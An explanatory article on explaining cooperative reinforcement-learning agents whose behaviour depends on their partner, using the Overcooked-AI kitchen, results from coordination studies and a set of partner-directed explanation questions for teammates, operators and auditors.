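# How to explain a cooperative agent whose behaviour depends on its partner

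## Cooperative agents and how their behaviour is explained

A cooperative agent is a robot or computer program that shares a task with a partner and succeeds or fails together with it. The partner may be a person or another program. Examples include a robot that helps somebody clear a kitchen and a computer-controlled team-mate in a video game. Engineers mostly train such agents instead of programming them step by step. Training usually produces a neural network, which calculates an action from numbers, and nobody can simply read the reason for the action from the calculation. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to supply these reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole way of acting, one stretch of behaviour, or one action in one situation.

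### Policies, shared reward and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, at each timestep and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's choices to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives, for each state, either a single action or a probability for every available action. The probability of action a in state s is written π(a|s). Running a policy produces a trajectory, a record of alternating states and actions. Someone without access to the inside of the network can still collect trajectories by watching the agent, and much explanation work starts from trajectories alone.

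Cooperation enters through the reward. In the two-player form that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, set out, a single reward function R(s, a, a′) pays both players. Here a is the agent's action and a′ the partner's, and the next state depends on both. An agent with policy π and a partner with policy π′ can then expect the score

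J(π, π′) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, a′ₜ) ],

which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over many episodes. J takes two policies. A cooperative policy has no score of its own, only a score with some partner, and a choice that is excellent beside one partner can be useless beside another.

A common way to train such a policy is self-play, in which the agent practises with a copy of itself and training searches for the π that maximises J(π, π). Self-play needs no human data and has produced programs that do very well against human experts at Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why that success should not carry over to shared tasks. In a two-player contest, an opponent's imperfect play only helps the agent, but in a shared task a partner's mistakes hurt both of them, most of all when the agent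 had counted on better play.

### The Overcooked-AI kitchen

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. It has become the standard test environment, and Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks move about a small grid. They have to put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 timesteps, fetch a dish, fill it from the pot and carry it to the serving counter. They repeat this as often as time allows, and each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work.

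Each cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, and "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on what the cook is holding and which tile it is facing. A cook with empty hands picks up an onion at an onion dispenser, a cook holding an onion drops it into a pot, and a cook holding soup delivers it at the serving counter. A reader therefore needs to know what the cook was holding and facing to interpret an "interact" entry in a log.

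CoGrid, a software library with its own version of the game, lays out the smallest kitchen as follows. (P is the pot, O an onion dispenser, D the dishes, S the serving counter and C an ordinary counter; dots are floor.)

```
C C P C C
O . . . O
C . . . C
C D C S C
```

Two cooks share six floor tiles and one pot here, so much of the difficulty lies in staying out of each other's way. Researchers call this layout "simple" or Cramped Room. All five standard layouts go by two names, and Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe what each demands:

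- In "unident_s" (Asymmetric Advantages) counters keep the cooks in separate halves. Each half has everything a soup needs, so each cook can manage alone, but the distances differ and the pair does better if the left cook serves and the right one cooks.
- In "random0" (Forced Coordination) a counter again divides the cooks, and this time it divides the equipment too. The left cook has to hand onions and dishes across to the right one, and neither can serve a soup alone.
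- "random1" (Coordination Ring) and "random3" (Counter Circuit) are loops of narrow corridor in which cooks can block each other. The long counter in the middle of "random3" offers a way round the problem, since a cook can pass onions over it.

The rules vary a little between versions. In CoGrid's *Overcooked*, soup takes 30 timesteps to cook, and both cooks also earn 3 points for an onion placed in a pot and 5 for soup lifted into a dish. Carroll and colleagues used similar small extra rewards early in training and gradually reduced them to zero. Anyone explaining a particular agent should check which rewards it trained on, because an agent rewarded for each onion may fill pots for reasons that have little to do with serving soup.

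How much the partner matters depends heavily on the layout. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents per layout by self-play, each from a different random start, and then paired every agent with its own copy and with each of the other nine. They then repeated the training, changing only the starting points of episodes, which now came from situations collected while mixed pairs were playing. Each agent still practised only with itself.

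| Layout | Own copy | Stranger | Stranger, after training from varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| unident_s | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| random0 | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| random1 | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| random3 | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In "random3", pairing the agent with a stranger lowers the score from 163 to 59, or from roughly eight soups to three at 20 points each. Most of the loss disappears in the last column, so the main problem was that a stranger's slightly different timing and movement put the agent into situations it had never met. Clashing strategies account for less of the loss, though separately trained agents do differ in some habits. Zhang and colleagues compared such self-play agents in "random3" at a moment when the agent stands just below the right-hand pot, facing left and holding an onion. Some policies favoured moving left and others favoured going up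 to the pot.

An agent's dependence on its partner's habits can be starker when the partner is a person. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents in the "unident_s" layout had come to use only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait for the person to serve a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. An observer who looked only at the agent and the pots would see the agent doing nothing. The identical scores above suggest that self-play agents trained separately don't have this problem with each other in that layout, presumably because they all learn much the same habits.

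Newer agents adapt better to their partners. Zhang and colleagues trained one with a varied population of partners in many generated kitchens. When playing with 73 people in two of the standard layouts, it outscored the five other agents tested, and the players rated it the most adaptable. This adaptability makes such an agent harder to explain, because more of its behaviour probably depends on its partner.

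Gessler and colleagues stress a limit of Overcooked as evidence. Both cooks see everything at all times, so neither has to work out what the other knows. Findings about explanations of Overcooked agents may not hold when the partner has private information.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here is an answer to a question someone asks about the agent's behaviour, such as "Why did it put the dish down?" or "What will it do when the soup is ready?" Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take this view from research on conversation. A complete listing of the network's weights would be perfectly accurate but would explain nothing to the person who asked about the dish. That person could follow a short answer in terms of the kitchen, but it might misdescribe the agent. Anyone who builds explanations therefore has to trade accuracy against ease of understanding.

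One approach is to make the policy readable from the start, which Saulières calls intrinsic explanation. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried this in "random3" with a two-level agent. A manager picks one of twelve named subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a worker turns it into steps. Because every move follows from a named subtask, the program can announce the current one to the human partner as it plays.

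The announcements showed little benefit among the 38 people who cooked with this agent. Those who received them averaged 114 points and those who did not averaged 125, but chance could easily produce this gap, and the sample was too small to detect moderate effects. People who heard the announcements also reported a weaker bond with the agent than people who read them or had none. One participant complained that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. This happens because the manager chooses again at every timestep, so an announcement can be true when the agent makes it and out of date a moment later. A readable policy can therefore accurately label the agent's current choice without letting the partner predict the next one.

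The alternative is to train an agent by whatever method works and explain it afterwards, or post hoc. Somebody runs the trained agent many times, stores the trajectories, and uses them to build a simpler, readable model that imitates the agent, which Saulières calls a surrogate model. It can be a decision tree, a list of rules, or a policy graph, which is a map of situations joined by the actions the agent took in them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues chose this approach because it requires no access to the network or the reward function, which suits an auditor examining another company's agent. The drawback is that every answer describes the surrogate, which may be wrong about the original. There is also little experience of using surrogates for agents with partners, since only three of the 26 tree or graph surrogates that Saulières lists, from papers up to 2024, deal with more than one agent.

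### Predicates

A surrogate that people can read must describe situations in terms they understand, and the network's own input does not provide such terms. The self-play network of Carroll and colleagues takes in the kitchen as 20 grids of numbers. Explainers replace these grids with predicates, which are simple statements about a situation that are true or false or take one of a few values. For example, "the pot is cooking" is true or false, while in "the agent holds an onion", "onion" could also be "dish", "soup" or "nothing". Other predicates give directions, such as "the next step towards the serving counter is down".

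A fixed list of predicates gives many different grid positions the same description, which makes it possible to count what the agent did each time that description applied. Suppose the recordings contain 50 moments when the agent held soup and directly faced the serving counter, and it pressed "interact" in 49 of them. An answer can be built from these counts. A longer list describes each moment more exactly, but each combination of predicates then appears less often in the recordings, so the counts are less reliable.

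The choice of predicates also determines what an explanation can contain. If the list covers only pots, onions, dishes and the agent's own hands, explanations cannot mention the other cook. Adding a predicate such as "the partner holds a dish" allows them to include what the partner is doing.

### Cause and purpose

An action can be explained by its cause, a condition that held before the action, or by its purpose, the result the action serves. If the agent picked up a dish, "because the pot was full" gives a cause and "to deliver soup" gives a purpose, and both can be true. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a person putting a pot of water on the hob. The person could explain this by saying that the pot was full and the hob was free, but a human cook would more likely say they were making pasta.

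*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, notes that in ordinary speech, asking for someone's reasons assumes that they acted intentionally, while asking for causes does not. The survey also describes factors that lie behind a reason but are not reasons themselves. A trained agent's reward function is one such factor. A reward of twenty points per delivery explains why the agent acts as though it wants soup at all, but it would be an odd answer to a question about one dish.

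People seem to prefer explanations that refer to a purpose, even when the explanations are about machines. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animated traffic scenes and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to address the car's goals, the higher the raters judged its quality, and no other feature predicted quality as well. It made no difference whether the writers believed that the car drove itself. Most of the explanations (73%) combined at least two kinds of answer, such as a cause and a purpose.

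These ratings measure how satisfying an explanation is, and a satisfying explanation can be false. Explanations that cite a purpose are especially prone to this, because the purpose is the observer's guess about a system that may contain nothing resembling a goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat the guess as a hypothesis and check it against recorded behaviour. They use this to calculate an intention value, which is the probability that the agent will fulfil that purpose.

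When Gyevnar and colleagues asked for purposes in the driving study, the writers mentioned other road users' actions less often than under the other prompts, even though such mentions also helped to predict a good rating. Someone who asks only about the agent's purpose can be satisfied with an answer that leaves the partner out.

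## When an explanation has to mention the partner

An explanation that leaves the partner out can miss more than a detail. It can make an orderly policy look random.

### A choice that looks like a coin toss

Suppose a pot needs one more onion, and the finished soup will need a dish. The agent's hands are empty. If the partner is carrying an onion, the agent fetches a dish. If the partner is carrying a dish, the agent fetches an onion. The partner carries each of them half the time. This cook is an invention, but a sensible team-mate might well follow the same rule. A hundred such moments would give these counts:

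| What the observer records about the partner | Agent fetches a dish | Agent fetches an onion |
|---|---|---|
| Partner holds an onion (50 moments) | 50 | 0 |
| Partner holds a dish (50 moments) | 0 | 50 |
| Nothing (100 moments) | 50 | 50 |

Somebody who records only the pot and the agent's hands gets the bottom row, and could honestly report that the agent picks at random. Entropy puts a number on this. If each action a has probability p(a), the uncertainty about the next action is

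H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a),

measured in bits. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. With the partner's hands in the description, one action always has probability 1, so the uncertainty is 0 bits and nothing is left to chance.

Trained agents rarely follow a rule this consistently. If the cook followed its rule only nine times in ten, knowing what the partner held would still leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the cook's action. The partner would then account for a little over half of the uncertainty, and the explanation would need something else to cover the rest.

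An explanation of a choice has to mention the partner when adding the partner to the description changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. If d is the description without the partner and q is what the observer knows about the partner, this means that π(a|d, q) differs from π(a|d). The result depends on what d already contains. If the partner only ever picked up an onion when the pot held exactly two, a predicate for the pot's contents might predict the agent's choice as well as the partner's action does. A change in the probabilities also doesn't prove that the agent is responding to the partner, because both cooks may be reacting to the same pot.

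### Is the partner just part of the environment?

The partner also affects what happens after the agent has acted. Write b for the partner's action and s′ for the next state. From the agent's side, the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s is

P(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π′(b|s) T(s′|s, a, b).

T stands for the rules of the game, which give the probability of each next state once both actions are known. The partner's policy π′ gives the probability of each partner action, and the sum weights the possible outcomes by these probabilities.

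In a game where two cooks both stay where they are if they try to step onto the same tile, an agent's chance of reaching an empty tile depends on its partner. If the partner heads for that tile three times in ten, the agent's step succeeds with probability 0.7. If the partner heads there nine times in ten, the probability is 0.1, even though the kitchen and the agent's policy are the same.

One could object that this makes the partner an ordinary part of the environment, like the pots, which also change state but need no special theory of explanation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two options for training: an agent can learn the other players' policies, or it can treat the players as noise and use single-agent methods. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also states that single-agent methods suffice if the other agents are not learning. Carroll and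 colleagues trained one of their agents this way. They built a program that imitated human players, made its moves part of the kitchen's dynamics, and trained the agent as if it were alone.

The objection is correct under two conditions, the first of which is that the state s includes the partner. A network that takes the whole kitchen as input meets this condition, but an explanation built from predicates may not, because the person who chose the predicates may have left out where the partner stands. The same description then covers moments when the partner is about to block the agent and moments when the partner is at the far end of the room. Calling the partner part of the environment doesn't justify leaving it out, since explanations often mention other parts of the environment, such as pots.

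The other condition is that the partner's policy stays fixed. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this condition rarely holds during training, because the other agents are also learning. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the same action in the same observed state can therefore lead to different outcomes, and the effect is stronger the less an agent knows about the others' policies.

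The problem continues after the agent's training ends, because people keep learning. In the "simple" layout, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup, even when a person was standing in the way. People learned this during the game and kept out of the way. An explanation based on the opening minutes would therefore overstate how often the agent gets stuck. Pooling recordings from different partners causes a similar error. If the two partners in the tile example appeared equally often, the average success rate would be 0.4, which is not the rate with either partner.

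### Four things the agent's behaviour can depend on

An agent's behaviour can depend on its partner's visible state, next move, general way of playing, or expectations of the agent. These dependencies need different explanations, and some are much easier to see in a recording than others.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear examples. Large language models wrote its cooking policies as ordinary program code, so a reader can find the lines that refer to the partner. The programs play in OvercookedV2 kitchens, where the recipe varies and often only one cook can see which soup to make. In one of these kitchens, a program by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a cook that cannot see the recipe. The program checks which ingredient the partner is holding and has the cook fetch more of it. The cook's behaviour depends on the partner's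 visible state, so a single snapshot of the kitchen is enough to explain it.

The same program also acts on the partner's likely next move. When the pot holds two ingredients and the partner is carrying a third, the cook waits instead of fetching an extra one. If the pot hasn't changed after six timesteps, the cook stops waiting. A log that left out the partner would show the cook standing idle beside an unfinished soup, but not that it was waiting because the partner seemed about to finish filling the pot.

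An explanation may also have to mention a move that the agent expected but the partner didn't make. Carroll and colleagues describe a person standing near both a dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The most efficient plan is for the person to bring the onion and the agent to serve the soup. An agent that assumes the person will follow this plan heads for a dish, even if the person is obviously about to take one too.

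The partner's general way of playing is harder to spot because it may not show in the current state. Zhang and colleagues paired their adaptive agent with partners from early, middle and late stages of training and compared its choices in identical states. In one "random1" state, the agent holds an onion, the top pot contains two and the right-hand pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is closer, apparently counting on the partner to add another onion. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to use the top pot to make sure of one soup.

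Zhang and colleagues then measured how strongly the agent's action was related to the partner's training stage, using states that the agent had visited more than ten times with partners of every stage. In all five standard layouts the relation was stronger than chance would produce. The agent may be judging skill itself, or it may be responding to something that goes with skill, such as speed. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs depends explicitly on speed. A cook who knows the recipe can press a button to display it, and the program times the presses by how quickly the partner has been adding ingredients. If the gap between ingredients grows from 12 timesteps to 30, one of the delays in the code grows from 3 timesteps to 15.

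Finally, an agent's behaviour can depend on what its partner expects of it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for a kitchen with three possible recipes, where both cooks have to settle on the same one without talking. It started with simple programs that ignored their partner, trained a second group of agents to work with those programs, and then trained a final agent to work with the second group. The second group learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The final agent learned to go first, committing before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it did, the partner took up its recipe 84% of the time. An explanation of why this agent picked up a tomato straight away therefore has to mention that its partner was waiting for it to choose a recipe.

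In a harder version, some partners could make only some of the recipes. The agent would pick up one ingredient and hold it. Partners who could use that ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 timesteps, compared with 29 for partners who could not. In 61% of the cases where the partner could not use it, the agent switched to a recipe the partner could make. If we ignore the partner, this looks like indecision. The behaviour fits an agent that reasons about its partner's expectations, but it doesn't establish whether the network represents those expectations internally.

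### Self-play agents and people in 2019

An agent can perform poorly when it has wrong expectations about its partner. Carroll and colleagues showed this by pairing self-play agents with a model that imitated human play and had been kept aside for testing. The agents scored very well in all five layouts when paired with copies of themselves, but with the human model they struggled to match the scores of a program that simply copied human moves.

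Some of this loss was unavoidable, since the imitation human was a weaker player. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with that partner. It scored far higher than the self-play agents, so much of the loss came from their own habits. The agent that had trained with the first imitation of human play scored between the two.

They then tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with imitated human play beat the self-play types in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The details varied by layout:

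- In "simple" and "random1" it outscored both the self-play agents and pairs of people. The self-play agents in "random1" usually expected everyone to circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way.
- In "unident_s" the result depended on which side the agent played. From one side it again beat both comparisons. From the other, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.
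- In "random0" and "random3" the imitation was a poor guide to how people play, and the agent trained with it did less well.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people adapt to an awkward partner and the imitation could not. Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games, mostly because the person was not really trying to cook. With those games included, the advantage over the plain self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

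Later work supports the general pattern. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, had 59 people play with two agents, one trained by self-play and one whose training randomly varied the rewards for jobs such as placing onions and delivering soup. Teams with the second agent delivered more soups in every layout except "random0", where one cook does all the jobs with varied rewards, so the training gave the other cook no useful variety.

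### Unfamiliar partners in 2026

As of late 2026, the best programs can work with unfamiliar programs almost as well as with their own copies. To produce them, Chirra and colleagues gave each language model up to two hours to write a policy, test it against itself and revise it. They told the model that its real partner would be an independently written policy. The finished policy runs without the language model. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with older methods in six OvercookedV2 kitchens. For Claude, a "stranger" is a policy from a separate run of the same model.

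| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, stranger | Best older method, stranger | Claude Fable 5.1, own copy | Claude Fable 5.1, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 174 | 172 |
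| Test-time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

In the two "Test-time" kitchens, the cooks have to work out what each other's signals mean while they play. One of Claude's programs weighs 17 possible meanings of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing, and updates those weights after deliveries. The cook's response to the same signal can therefore change during a game even though its code doesn't, so an explanation needs to include some of the history between the two cooks.

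Policies from different companies' models also worked together better than the older methods did with their own kind, so the results don't depend on pairing two runs of one model, which may cooperate easily because they think alike. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra beat every older method even though it couldn't name any of the six kitchens. Weaker models did much worse, and even strong ones sometimes did poorly. In "Test-time Wide", Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 points to 120 with strangers.

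Some cooperation also rests on a convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only because both sides follow it. In the card game Hanabi, players give each other hints about cards that their holders cannot see. Chirra and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1's policies with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The policies averaged 14.9 points without a description of the conventions and 20.3 with one, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. Besides listing the cards, an explanation of one of these hints has to give the convention that the partner uses to interpret it.

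Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with live players, so the recent evidence on people comes from studies of other agents, which compared more similar methods. In the *NestRL* kitchen, 25 people completed 79.6% of episodes with the agent that had learned to lead, compared with 52.0% with the strongest rival, and their success rate with it rose as they played. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played a game in which each side saw only part of the situation. They scored highest with an agent trained to predict its partner's intentions, and most often ranked it first. Agents trained together still readily fail with new partners, though. In the *NestRL* kitchen, agents that Biswas and colleagues trained in pairs succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with others.

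### When the partner can be left out

An explanation may have to mention the partner even when each side can do the task alone. Either side can make soup alone in the "unident_s" kitchen, but Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents stood there waiting for people to use the top pot.

Looking at what the agent does is safer. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted the occasions when one cook's action made the other's possible, such as putting down an onion that the other then picked up. They counted an exchange as constructive only if the object eventually contributed to the goal and the cooks weren't just passing it back and forth.

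Four types of agent played "random3", a layout where one cook can do everything, with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the central counter. Two types never used these onions, and the other two left 76% and 89% of them unused. With 36 students as partners, the four types ignored between 70% and 98% of the students' attempts to cooperate in "random3", but only 37% to 41% in "random0", where neither cook can serve soup alone. A good score was also not a reliable sign of teamwork in "random3", where score barely correlated with constructive exchanges (0.19, compared with 0.81 in "random0").

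If an agent ignores every onion its partner offers, an explanation of where it gets its onions can leave the partner out. Explanations of its other behaviour may still need to mention the partner. Biswas and colleagues counted exchanges of objects, so an agent with a count of zero may still step aside for its partner or wait for a free pot. The partner can also affect the results of choices it didn't influence. For example, an agent may set off for the serving counter regardless of who is nearby, but arrive late because its partner blocked the corridor. An explanation of the delay then has to mention the partner, even though an explanation of the destination doesn't.

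Whether an explanation has to mention the partner can therefore differ between two actions of the same agent. In the "random1" layout, the agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with imitated human play kept to the shorter route when it was carrying a dish to collect soup, even with a person in the way. When it was carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen. The distance to the pot explains the dish route well enough, but an explanation of the onion route has to include the person.

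## Deciding who is asking and which questions to answer

An explanation that has to mention the partner can't cover everything about the partner. What it should include depends on who wants the explanation and what they will do with it. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley et al., 2017) mentions a game player whose computer-controlled ally is blocking the way, and a commander whose military robot has dropped one important goal to pursue another. Both might ask why, but the player wants to get past, while the commander wants a justification for the robot's change of plan.

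### Teammates, operators and auditors

A teammate asks during the task and has a second or two for the answer. In Fernandes and Sardinha's kitchen study, an agent announced its current subtask to its human partner. The game ran at ten frames a second, so a soup cooks in two seconds if each frame is one timestep. The teammate can usually see what the agent is doing and mainly needs to know what it will do next, to choose a move that fits.

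An operator supervises the work and has seconds to minutes to step in when something goes wrong. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that people need to see what automation is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily. According to Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, flight computers on commercial jets often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When two agents share a task, an operator also needs to know which of them is waiting for the other.

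A developer or auditor works from recordings after the task and can spend hours or days on them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues list four uses for an explanation: justifying behaviour, finding and correcting faults, improving the agent, and learning what it knows. For most of these, a pattern across many situations is more useful than an explanation of one moment. Developers can often rerun the agent with a different partner, but an outside auditor may have only the recordings.

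One choice can therefore need several explanations. For example, the invented cook fetches whichever item its partner isn't carrying, so it fetches a dish when the partner has the onion. A teammate in the middle of a game may need only the word "dish". An operator could use a longer message: "The agent is fetching a dish, and the soup won't start until its partner adds the onion." A developer would want to know how often the agent made the same choice in similar recorded moments. The same person may want more than one of these explanations. A player with no time to read during the game might like the longer message in the break.

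Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, recommend an established method for finding what each person needs to know. The designer lists the person's goals, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision requires. Their example is a planetary rover with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its research. Both need to know the planned research activities, but many of their other needs differ, and giving everything to both could overload them. In the kitchen, a teammate with empty hands has to decide whether to pick up an onion or a dish. To decide, the teammate needs to know the agent's next item, but probably not its preferred route to the serving counter.

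### Where the questions come from

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) present a system that lets robots answer three kinds of question from the people they work with: when the robot takes a given action, why it did or didn't take an action in a particular situation, and what it will do in a given situation. These questions are a good starting point because an explainer can answer them from recorded behaviour. But as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out, the answers cover only immediate actions, not the agent's goals. The questions also don't refer to a partner.

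The psychologists Knobe and Malle observe that people mostly explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons, meaning the beliefs, desires and values that somebody acted on. A human cook might fetch a dish because she wants to serve soup and believes the other cook is about to fill the pot. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people will expect the same kind of explanation from machines, because they assign human-like traits to them. An explanation that cites a machine's beliefs or purpose still needs separate evidence.

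The most useful theory for the partner is about how people work together. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, reserve the term "joint activity" for work in which the parties intend to act together and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are therefore not engaged in joint activity. The parties must be able to predict and redirect each other, and they need common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that they share and keep up to date. Common ground makes short messages sufficient. When a relay runner shouts "stick", the runner in front knows to hold out a hand. Common ground also makes inaction informative, because someone who knows the routine can infer from a partner's waiting that something is missing.

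Klein and colleagues use a two-car convoy to show what can go wrong without a clear agreement to work together. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he plans to follow Alice, but he isn't sure that she has agreed to lead. When she turns down a series of side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him. Anyone who abandons a joint activity therefore owes the others a signal. For a cooperative agent, this means that people need to know what it is relying on them for and what would make it change its plan. Such explanations may be especially important when the agent adapts to its partner. In *Ten challenges*, Klein, Woods and colleagues expect more adaptable agents to be less predictable, which could make people reluctant to adapt in return.

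Sanneman and Shah sort explanations by the kind of awareness they support. Perception covers what the system is doing, and comprehension covers why. Projection covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to act differently. Projection needs its own explanations because knowing the reason for one action doesn't always let people predict the next. Someone might know that the cook fetched a dish because its partner had an onion, but not know what it would do if the partner's hands were empty.

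### Eight questions about one scene

The following list synthesises this work, with each question worded for a partner to ask. It has not been tested as a set. In the scene, the pot needs one more onion, the partner is carrying one, and the agent's hands are empty. We also assume that the agent usually goes on to fill its dish and serve the soup.

1. *What will you do now, given what I am doing?* The agent will fetch a dish, since the partner has the onion.
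2. *When do you take a subtask and when do you leave it to me?* The agent fetches the dish when the partner is carrying an onion, and leaves the dish to the partner when the partner is already carrying one.
3. *Why this and not that?* The agent chose a dish over an onion because the partner already has the one onion that the pot needs.
4. *What are you trying to bring about, and what are you counting on me for?* The agent's actions lead towards a served soup, but only if the partner puts the onion in the pot.
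5. *What did you take me to be doing?* Suppose the partner leaves the onion on a counter. It is tempting to explain that the agent expected the partner to fill the pot. But this cook's rule uses only what the partner is holding, so all one can truthfully answer is that the partner had an onion.
6. *What would you have done had I acted otherwise?* If the partner had picked up a dish instead, the agent would have fetched an onion.
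7. *Who does what, in what order?* The partner adds the onion, and the agent collects the soup and serves it. The agent can fetch the dish at any point before the soup is ready.
8. *What would make you switch?* If the partner swaps the onion for a dish before the agent has picked anything up, the agent will go for an onion.

With such a simple cook, several questions can be answered with the same fact about the partner's hands, but with more complicated agents the answers differ. For example, the program described earlier waits for its partner to finish filling the pot. "The partner has the last ingredient" explains why the program is waiting, but to know when it will stop waiting, the partner also needs to know the program's time limit.

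The questions differ more in what somebody has to find out about the partner, and in where that information can come from.

| Question | Information about the partner | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| What will you do now? | What the partner is holding, and where the partner is and is heading | The present situation |
| When do you take a subtask? | The partner's situation each time the agent took the subtask or left it | Recordings of many situations |
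| Why this and not that? | The fact about the partner that separates the two choices | Recordings that contain both choices |
| What are you counting on me for? | The partner's steps that the result depends on, and how often partners take them | Recordings that run on to the result |
| What did you take me to be doing? | The agent's estimate of the partner's aim or next move, if it forms one | The agent's program or internal workings; behaviour gives only indirect evidence |
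| What if I had acted otherwise? | A different action by the partner, and the agent's response to it | Reruns, or similar recorded situations |
| Who does what, in what order? | The partner's subtasks, and which of them the agent has to wait for | Recordings of both players over whole episodes |
| What would make you switch? | The smallest change by the partner that alters the agent's choice, and how long it has to last | Reruns with small changes, or recordings in which the agent changed course |

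Recordings of the agent alone are of little use for explaining the division of work, because the partner may decide who does what. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI cook seemed more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in the pot, with no observable change in the team's performance. An auditor who saw only the AI cook's log might conclude that it prefers onions, when it was handling them because the person had taken over delivering the dishes.

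The agent's view of its partner is the hardest information to obtain, but some agents are designed to put it into words. Every 75 timesteps, the agent in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a language model to write down what it infers about the human player. In one note, the agent suggests that the player is prioritising the orders with the least time left. This is close to a direct answer to "What did you take me to be doing?", but someone would still have to check that the agent's later actions depended on the note.

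A statement of purpose may also have to cover more than one aim. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes a self-driving car that starts to change lanes, then brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. Montese suggests explaining that the car was pursuing both the lane change and safety until it detected the other vehicle, and then put safety first. To account for both the car's aims and the change in priority, the explanation has to mention the other vehicle. Montese's method for extracting such priorities from behaviour is still in development.

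### Experiments with human teammates

The clearest evidence that the recipient of an explanation matters comes from *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022). It reports two experiments in *Minecraft* in which a person and a simulated robot built a four-level house out of 89 pieces. Only the person could place pieces, while the robot gathered materials and made tools and parts. The robot classified the person as building, chopping or crafting, then used a small decision tree to choose its own next job accordingly.

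Explanations came in two forms. One was a short phrase naming the current job, such as "Craft Axe". The other was the decision tree with the active branch highlighted, so that people could see which facts led to the choice.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each: one with the phrase, one with the tree and one with no explanation. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered questions about it. Neither explanation improved their knowledge of what was going on, presumably because they could already see both players' screens. Both improved their understanding of the robot's decisions, the tree more than the phrase. The tree also helped people predict what the robot would do, but the phrase did not help significantly more than no explanation.

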